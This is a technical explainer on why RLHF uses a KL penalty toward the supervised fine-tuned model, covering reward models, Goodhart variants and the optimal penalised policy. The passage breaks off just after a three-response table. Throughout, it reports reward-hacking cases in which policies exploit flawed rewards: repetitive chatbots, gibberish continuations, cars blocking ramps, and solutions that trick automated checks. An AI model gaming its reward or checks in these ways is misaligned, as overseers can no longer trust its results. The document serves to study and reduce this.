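# Why staying close to the supervised fine-tuned model guards against over-optimising a reward model in RLHF

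## What are the SFT model, the reward model and the KL penalty?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and developers still use it as one of several stages after pretraining. Most of them also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from what it was before reinforcement learning. The usual argument for the penalty is that the scores are reliable only for text similar to what the reward model was trained on.

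### The SFT model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model continues documents, so it may not answer a question it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which a pretrained model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since that extends the pattern.

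Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by continuing training, with the same next-token objective, on examples people write of the kind of responses they want. The result is the SFT model. The best-known account of the full RLHF process is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from a team of about 40 contractors, who also wrote the example responses.

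A single prompt can show what each stage does. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he has his first ever date the next day, when he and the girl will cycle to the beach. In his own 21-word summary, he says that he has a first date at the beach, is terrified, and wants to know what to bring and do. The researchers produced the SFT model by fine-tuning a pretrained model on a filtered set of about 120,000 posts with summaries like this one. The SFT model's 25-word summary of the beach post accurately mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do, but it leaves out that this is his first date, which is why he is asking.

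### The reward model

The SFT objective doesn't distinguish between a slip in wording and a missing fact, and it trains the model to imitate the bad examples in the data as well as the good ones. So the next stage collects human judgements instead of demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries of each post from several sources, showed them to contractors in pairs and asked which was better. The resulting dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time, on about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

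The reward model learns from these pairs. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, but in place of the final layer that produces token probabilities it has one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. To connect such numbers with choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depend only on the difference between their scores:

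$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the average of the following loss, in which y_w is the response that the contractor preferred and y_l the one that lost:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores a summary of the beach post 1.2 if it mentions the first date and 0.2 if it does not. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the fuller summary is σ(1), or 73%. If the contractor preferred it, the loss is 0.31. If the contractor chose the other, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the two scores towards each other. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

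The reward model's scores are a noisy estimate of what people think. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from four-fifths of the contractors, the models correctly predicted the remaining contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. Researchers therefore distinguish the *proxy reward*, the score that training maximises, from the *true reward*, the quality that the score is supposed to track.

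### Reinforcement learning and over-optimisation

In the last stage, the language model is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It begins as another copy of the SFT model. It receives prompts without human-written answers (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), writes a response to each, and gets a score from the reward model. These projects train it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes the tokens of a response more probable when the response scores better than a learned forecast, and less probable when it scores worse. PPO also clips each update, which discourages large changes to the probabilities in a single step. But clipping limits change only relative to a recent version of the policy, so many small steps can still move it far from the SFT model.

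For the beach post, the policy from this stage wrote a 28-word summary that includes the first ever date, the cycling, and the man being nervous and excited. Contractors preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times the size. Stiennon and colleagues found that, for the 6.7-billion-parameter models, about a third of the gap in preference between the policy and the SFT model was due to the policy's longer summaries.

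A little extra length may improve a summary, since it leaves room for the first date. But if length raises the score, training can keep making summaries longer after readers stop benefiting. *Over-optimisation* is training that keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may earn a very high proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward no longer tracks the goal.

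In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot on a reward that combined signs that the human partner was enjoying the conversation, such as cheerful words, laughter and long replies, with some credit for asking questions. Trained on that reward alone, the bot asked a question at every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with results like "where did you say to me?". Human raters gave it 2.4 out of 7 for fluency, and gave 3.2 to a bot whose training included a penalty for departing from the original language model. The researchers wrote the reward formula by hand, and it was easier to exploit than a learned reward model. The penalised bots drew more positive reactions from people than the original model did, but raters saw no gain in quality. Jaques and colleagues attributed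 this to rewards that left out much of what makes a conversation good.

### Measuring the distance from the SFT model

A penalty for moving away requires a measure of distance. RLHF uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity from information theory. If π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π_SFT(y|x) the probability that the SFT model gives to the same response, the divergence for prompt x is

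$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the SFT model. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the *nat*. A response with a log ratio of one nat is e (about 2.7) times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The SFT model is the *reference model* here, the frozen model from which the divergence is measured.

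KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, so it is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, and the SFT model gives each a probability of 50% while the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence from policy to SFT model is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.37 nats. In the other direction, which averages over the SFT model's responses instead of the policy's, it is 0.51 nats. If the policy drops the second response altogether, the divergence is 0.69 nats in the first direction and infinite in the other. RLHF uses the first direction, which Lambert calls the reverse KL. It penalises a policy heavily for often writing what the SFT model would hardly ever write, but only mildly for no longer writing some of the things the SFT model would.

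No one can list every response of 30 or 300 tokens, but the calculation does not require it. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)} = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

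Here is the sum for a response of four tokens, "first ever date tomorrow", with invented probabilities.

| Token | SFT model | Policy | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| ever | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| date | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| tomorrow | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| Whole response | 0.0040 | 0.0192 | 1.57 |

In the last row, 0.0192 is 4.8 times 0.0040, and the logarithm of 4.8 is 1.57, which confirms the arithmetic. Most of the total comes from the opening token, because reinforcement learning has made the policy four times as likely to start with "first". Once the policy has written "first ever", both models are likely to write "date" next. The final token has a negative log ratio because the policy is slightly less likely than the SFT model to continue that way. A whole response can also have a negative log ratio, and only the average over the policy's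 responses has to be zero or more. Software estimates that average from responses the policy already has to write during training. Each token adds a term, so long answers tend to accumulate more nats than short ones, and a figure from a summarisation experiment does not carry over directly to a chatbot.

### The penalised reward

With a score and a measure of distance, the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises is

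$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}$$

The second term, averaged over the policy's responses, is β times the KL divergence. This is the *KL penalty*, and β, the *KL coefficient*, is how much reward the policy must gain to justify one more nat of divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to the SFT model but also prevents some improvements that the reward model has correctly identified. A small β lets the policy collect more reward, including reward that reflects the reward model's mistakes.

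Suppose that the SFT model averages a score of 0.2, and that the policy averages 1.2 with a KL divergence of 1.57 nats from the SFT model. The SFT model's divergence from itself is zero, so its penalised reward is 0.2 whatever the coefficient β. With β at 0.1, the policy's penalised reward is 1.2 − 0.16 = 1.04, well above the SFT model's. With β at 1, it falls to −0.37, below the SFT model's. The two are equal when β is about 0.64. The Bradley-Terry formula also roughly relates β to people's choices. With β at 0.1, an extra nat of divergence must raise the score by at least 0.1 to offset the penalty, and a score difference of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. This interpretation holds only while the scores keep their original scale, and some projects rescale them.

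The reward model scores a response only once it is complete, but the log ratio can be computed at every token, so Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty token by token. In the example, the policy incurs a penalty of 1.39β as soon as it writes "first" and receives the score after "tomorrow". The InstructGPT objective also included a reward for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. This term was added because reinforcement learning had made the models worse at some standard language tasks, and it recovered most of the lost performance.

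### Where the penalty came from

The penalty predates the use of human comparisons to train language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) borrowed it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy. They trained a small network to continue melodies from a collection of 30,000 songs, then improved it by reinforcement learning with rules from music theory, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. They kept a frozen copy of the original network as the reference. Their objective was the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence. Multiplying this by c gives the modern formula, with c in place of β.

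The rules did not fully describe good music, so the penalty was there to preserve what the network had learned from real songs. A network trained on the rules alone ended up choosing notes that the frozen copy gave an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 options would give. The penalised networks stayed closer to the frozen copy and still learned most of the rules. In the best of them, the share of notes in excessive repetitions fell from 63% to almost nothing. In a second experiment, on designing drug-like molecules, long chains of carbon atoms exploited the reward by scoring unrealistically well on one of the chemical measures. The researchers also amended the reward in that experiment.

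Jaques and colleagues applied the method to dialogue in the 2019 chatbot experiments. Later that year Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined it with a reward model learned from human comparisons and with GPT-2, then OpenAI's large language model. They credited the earlier work for the penalty and wrote the penalised reward in the form above, with β either constant or adjusted during training. For summarisation, their reference was the pretrained GPT-2, not an SFT model. For tasks of writing in a given style, it was GPT-2 after further training on books. Besides keeping the policy where the reward model was valid, the researchers relied on the penalty in the style tasks to keep passages coherent and on topic, because contractors judged only their style.

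Stiennon and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT, and said the penalty was meant to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model. Lambert writes that a KL penalty measured from a reference model is still the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026, and that the reference is usually the SFT model but sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

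## Why would reward scores be less reliable far from the SFT model?

The case for the KL penalty starts from where the reward model's training data came from. In steps, it goes like this:

1. People compared responses that came mostly from the SFT model and its close relatives, and the reward model learned from those comparisons.
2. A learned model usually predicts well on inputs like its training data, and can be wrong by any amount on other inputs.
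3. So the scores track the true reward for responses that the SFT model is fairly likely to write, and may not track it for responses that the SFT model would hardly ever write.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, including those that score highly by mistake.
5. A policy with a small KL divergence from the SFT model mostly writes responses that the SFT model could plausibly have written.
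6. So such a policy mostly earns scores that deserve some trust.

Step 4 makes the errors dangerous because PPO raises the probability of an overrated response each time the policy generates it. If the policy never changed, overrating one response in a thousand would hardly affect the average score.

People sometimes also defend the penalty by arguing that the SFT model behaves acceptably because it imitates examples that people wrote, so a policy that stays close to it will too. This argument doesn't depend on the reward model and would hold even if the scores were random numbers. It supports the claim that developers get back a usable model if the penalty is strong enough to cancel the reinforcement learning. The argument from training data is still needed to show that scores are more accurate near the SFT model.

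A reward model trained on a bad model's responses may be very good at identifying the worst ones. Using a good SFT model doesn't make a reward model more accurate if the reward model was trained on quite different text.

### What the penalty was meant to do

Besides validity and coherence, Ziegler and colleagues gave a third reason for their penalty: it acts as an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many different responses. This follows from the definition of KL divergence, since the penalty splits into two terms:

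$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, and H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is zero if the policy always writes the same response and grows as its responses become more varied. The other term is the average log probability that the reference model gives to the policy's responses. It is higher when the policy writes text the reference model would be likely to write.

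Samples from one of their experiments show why the second term matters. The policy continued passages from books, and its reward came from a classifier they had trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. With neither a penalty nor an entropy bonus, two continuations of the same passage both contained the string "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". With an entropy bonus alone, the continuations differed from each other but were still gibberish. The classifier was trained on real reviews, which presumably did little to teach it to give low scores to strings of positive adverbs.

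Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration and deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also stops the policy from producing summaries too different from those in the reward model's training data. Both teams therefore gave the training data as a reason for the penalty. Neither gave the reference model's good behaviour as a reason, although the hope for coherent passages assumes that its text is fluent.

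### When the reference model behaves badly

That claim would have been false in the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. Their reference model was the pretrained GPT-2, which had no example summaries to learn from and received only the text of a Reddit post or news article followed by "TL;DR:". The researchers checked its summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles, and found that only 6 in each set kept to what the source supported. They then trained a policy with a penalty for moving away from this model. The policy's summaries were accurate for 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles, and contractors preferred them to the reference model's summaries 96% and 91% of the time, respectively.

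So training with a penalty can produce a large improvement even when the reference model is unacceptable. These runs do not show that the penalty contributed to the improvement, because the researchers report no summarisation run without a penalty. The improvement was also limited, since the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. But the runs do show that the reference model was an unsafe fallback, because a penalty strong enough to keep the policy at the reference model would have produced a summariser that was wrong four times out of five.

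A coding error in the same project reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy towards text that the reward model scored lowest. The researchers had told contractors to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy learned to write only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The text was still fluent because the penalty kept the policy writing natural language.

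A proper SFT model is a better fallback. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, contractors rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 to 20% of the larger SFT model's summaries, 23% of the human-written ones, and 45% of those from the policy after reinforcement learning. The SFT model was about as good as the people it imitated, but staying with it would have meant giving up a large gain.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

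The argument from training data describes one form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies them to reward models, in experiments where a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges.

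Regressional failure comes from noise. If the proxy is the true reward plus random error, then choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. Write r for the proxy reward and r* for the true reward, and suppose that r* and the noise are independent, normally distributed and average zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}\; r$$

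If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, a response that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected true reward of 4. The scores are too high, but a higher score still predicts a higher true reward. If this were the only kind of error, a KL penalty would lower the true reward without any benefit.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Suppose longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to prefer length in general, even though extra length stops helping past some point. To illustrate with invented numbers, let the true quality of an answer of L tokens be 0.02L − 0.00004L², and let nearly all of the SFT model's answers have between 50 and 150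 tokens. A reward model that can represent only straight lines would fit that range well with 0.3 + 0.012L.

| Length (tokens) | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 250 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

For answers of 50 to 150 tokens, the score is never off by more than 0.1 and ranks every pair correctly. Quality peaks at 250 tokens, and the score ranks every pair of longer answers in the wrong order. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, meaning that the simplified relationship was good enough only for the cases people had observed. They also describe a change of regime, where even a correctly learned relationship stops applying. For example, a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The length problem also occurs in practice, as Gao and colleagues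 mention other experiments, in the InstructGPT setting, whose policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

Length can also illustrate causal failure. Perhaps informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality without improving it. A reward model may still learn to score length, and training can then raise the score by padding answers. An answer padded from 80 tokens to 120 is still an ordinary length for the SFT model.

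Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be untrue, the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model in this way, and they warned against extrapolating their results to systems that could.

Of the four, staying close to the SFT model should mainly limit the extremal kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, compares extremal failure to extrapolation and regressional failure to interpolation, and observes that typical outputs avoid the extremal kind. In the example above, a policy whose answers stay below 150 tokens cannot exploit the reward model's mistake about 400-token answers, however much it is optimised. But noise affects even the scores of the SFT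 model's own responses, padding can raise scores at ordinary lengths, and an adversary may not need strange text.

Gao and colleagues found that the true reward first rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. The simple noise in the formula cannot cause a fall, and they expected extremal failure to be mainly responsible. Their inference is reasonable, but the experiments did not separate the mechanisms, and noise with a different distribution could also make the true reward fall.

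### A definition of a good proxy

Step 3 of the argument relies on scores that "track" the true reward near the SFT model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, made this precise. They start from a *base policy*, some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind, and require the proxy and true rewards to be correlated over what that policy does. With the SFT model as the base policy and one response per prompt, the condition is

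$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\left[\frac{r(x,y) - \bar r}{\sigma_r}\cdot\frac{r^*(x,y) - \bar r^*}{\sigma_{r^*}}\right] > 0$$

where the bars are averages and the σs are standard deviations, all over the SFT model's responses. The quantity ρ is the usual correlation coefficient. In the length example, it is above 0.99 for answers spread evenly between 50 and 150 tokens, and below −0.99 for answers spread evenly between 350 and 450.

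The definition sets no limit on the proxy's errors for responses that the SFT model never writes, because the average doesn't include them. The definition also fits how developers build reward models. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the training comparisons come from the SFT model's responses, and the reward model does well on new responses from the same source, the condition should hold. Separately, they define *reward hacking* as optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy had, so whether a result counts as reward hacking depends on how good the base policy was.

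In one of their examples, which doesn't involve language, a policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is the average speed of the vehicles. When the self-driving cars behave like human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But when the researchers trained a policy on speed alone, its cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left the vehicles behind them stuck. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic would not have revealed this flaw in the proxy.

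In all five of their test environments, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated under the base policy, but that this correlation broke down when they optimised the proxy without restraint. One of the five was RLHF, with a large reward model supplying the true reward and a smaller one the proxy. There, the median true reward fell from 16.4 for the SFT model to 9.2 after unrestrained optimisation. They also proved a lower bound on the true reward that drops as the policy moves away from the base policy, though the proof doesn't use KL divergence to measure that distance.

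A positive correlation is still a weak condition. A ρ of 0.2 would meet it, and because ρ is an average, it may be positive even when the reward model overrates a common type of response.

### Evidence from fresh labels

If the errors come from the policy's distance from the original model, new comparisons of the current policy's responses should help correct them. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by collecting labels in two ways. In the offline runs, contractors compared only responses from the original model. In the online runs, they also compared responses from the policy as it changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

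For summarisation, contractors preferred the online policy to the offline one when both were trained with 60,000 labels. On Reddit posts, they preferred it 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results. On news articles, they preferred it 65% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that the offline policy's summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate. On the style tasks, where the policy continued a passage in a cheerful or descriptive way, online labels made no clear difference. Contractors chose the online policy's text 50% of the time on one task and 52% on the other. The researchers suggest this may be because the style tasks need so little data. The continuations were also only 24 tokens long, compared with up to 75 for summaries, which perhaps left the policy less room to stray.

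These results fit the argument, but the evidence is noisy. In another comparison on Reddit posts, an online policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, so chance differences between runs may be about as large as the benefit of online labelling. Contractors also favoured copied sentences, perhaps because copying is quick to check, so the online reward model may have learned more about the contractors' habits than about good summaries.

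Online labelling was also awkward to run, so Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches instead. Their pairs included summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the people who wrote the posts. Because these comparisons covered more than the SFT model's own output, the reward model's scores can be reliable for a wider range of summaries, and that range can grow with each batch.

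*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, used a range of reward models to train one SFT model, Tulu 8B SFT, with PPO. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave similar results. But results dropped significantly when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy's, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The drop from unfamiliar prompts also shows a gap in the argument for staying close to the SFT model. KL divergence compares two models' responses to the same prompt. If that prompt is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, the scores may be unreliable even when the policy is identical to the SFT model.

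Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of very different quality. Accuracy predicted policy quality better for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a model and keeps the one that scores highest, than for PPO with no KL penalty. We would expect this if scores become less reliable farther from the original model, because best-of-n sampling can return only responses that model wrote, while PPO can change the policy so that it writes very different ones.

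### Accuracy on the current policy's responses

The most direct test is to measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses as training proceeds. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this in a toy problem where each "response" is a point on a plane. They drew pairs of points from the current policy and counted how often the reward model and the true reward ranked each pair the same way. Accuracy started high but fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose for a while and then declined.

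Collecting more comparisons from the SFT model might not have helped. Even with unlimited data, training would find the reward model that best fits the SFT model's responses. A different reward model would generally fit the current policy's responses better, unless the network can represent the true reward exactly. In the length example, a million more answers of 50 to 150 tokens would barely move the straight line.

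Ackermann and colleagues therefore reweight the old comparisons. A comparison counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the SFT model to write its two responses. If one response is 4.8 times as likely as it was under the SFT model and the other is half as likely, the weight is 4.8 × 0.5 = 2.4. In the toy problem, retraining the reward model with these weights made it accurate again near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible.

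Ackermann and colleagues also tried the method on language models, without any new labels. For a one-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, the win rate against human-written summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. This supports the argument less strongly than the size of the gain suggests. They report the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's samples only for the toy problem. In the language experiments, they also measured the KL penalty from a more recent policy after each retraining. In single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain did not require a corrected reward model. The correction was also slight, because they flattened the weights to keep training stable, and a comparison that should have counted a thousand times as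 much as another counted less than 1% more.

In one recent case, the reward stayed accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps on questions with an answer key. The reward came from a judge model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 of the policy's answers against the key, and none of those answers had been used to calibrate the judge. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, even though the answers grew longer.

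A change in the policy's responses therefore does not necessarily make the scores worse. But 100 steps is a short run, and whether a response matches an answer key does not depend on its style or length. A reward model for summaries or advice has to score style and length, and it learns how to do so only from human comparisons.

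## How does the penalty hold the optimiser back?

The penalised reward has an exact maximum, so we can calculate how common overrated responses would become if the optimiser worked perfectly.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt x, and suppose that the policy can give any probabilities to its responses. Training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}\right]$$

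A common way to find the maximum uses Lagrange multipliers, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, does. A shorter one, close to that of Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. First, write r as β log exp(r/β) and move it inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

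The bottom of the fraction would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all responses. It adds up to some other number, Z(x), so divide by that number and call the result π*:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting π* back in gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

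Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy affects only the last term, which is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, the SFT model with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from π*. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same result for tasks with many steps.

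The derivation requires Z(x) to be finite, which it always is if the scores have an upper limit. No one can compute π* for a real language model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding the probability of even one next token under π* would mean summing over every possible continuation. PPO only approximates π*, using responses it samples during training.

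Comparing two responses removes Z(x):

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2|x)}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Only differences in score affect the optimisation, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point has no effect. The scale of the scores matters because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty weight β.

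If two responses have the same score, the best penalised policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the SFT model, whatever the value of β. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies this to training in which an automatic check supplies the reward. Suppose the SFT model writes 20 honest solutions for every one that tricks the check, and both kinds pass. The best penalised policy then also writes 20 honest solutions for every trick. A stronger penalty makes both kinds rarer but can't favour the honest ones.

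### The SFT model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, noticed that π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. The prior is the SFT model, and the likelihood is exp(r/β). They assume that scores never exceed zero, so that exp(r) can be a probability. For example, if r is the log of the probability that a response is inoffensive and β is 1, the best penalised policy is exactly the SFT model conditioned on the response being inoffensive. A response with a 50% chance of giving offence then becomes half as likely as before, relative to one that is certain to be inoffensive.

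On this reading, β determines how much the evidence counts. Halving β squares the likelihood, as if a second, independent source had given the same scores. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes training without a penalty as an infinite update, in which the model treats the reward as absolute truth. The paper suggests bounding the rewards to limit the update. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

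Korbak and colleagues also use this reading to separate two kinds of failure. The target π* may be a bad policy, or training may fail to reach a good one. A response that the reward model overrates is a failure of the first kind, so improving the optimiser only brings the policy closer to the bad target. The Bayesian reading explains the form of the penalty, but it can't correct inaccurate evidence from the reward model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

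### Collapse without the penalty

Without the penalty, training maximises only the average score. That average is highest when the policy always writes the top-scoring response, or chooses only among the top-scoring responses if several tie. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. They cite experiments, from translation to code generation, in which maximising a reward made text less fluent and less varied.

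Collapse doesn't require any error in the reward. Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write two excellent summaries, and a perfect reward scores them 1.00 and 0.99. The best unpenalised policy never writes the second summary. The best penalised policy writes it 47.5% of the time when β is 0.1, but less than once in 20,000 responses when β is 0.001.

Korbak and colleagues argue for keeping a full distribution over responses even in summarisation, where a single best summary might seem enough. They say that the distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. The second reason doesn't apply to a perfect reward, because the top-scoring response would then be the best one, however probable it was. The case against collapsing to a single response is stronger for requests such as "write me a story", where people would want different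 answers on different days.

Researchers disagree about why policies lose variety even with a penalty. Hubinger and colleagues treat the loss of variety as a departure from the ideal posterior. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the policy that best satisfies the objective often has little variety, because small differences in score become exponential differences in probability. Which explanation fits depends on β. In the example of the two summaries, a policy that always wrote the first would be far from the target at β = 0.1 but would almost match it at β = 0.001.

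*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case where both explanations contribute. If valid answers score 1 and all others 0, the ideal policy approaches the SFT model restricted to valid answers, which may be quite varied, as β shrinks. But a real network can't fit that distribution exactly. The paper predicts that a small β will then favour networks that write a few valid answers very reliably, because the objective rewards reliability more than variety.

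### An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000

To see what happens when the reward is wrong, suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | SFT probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 5 | −5 |

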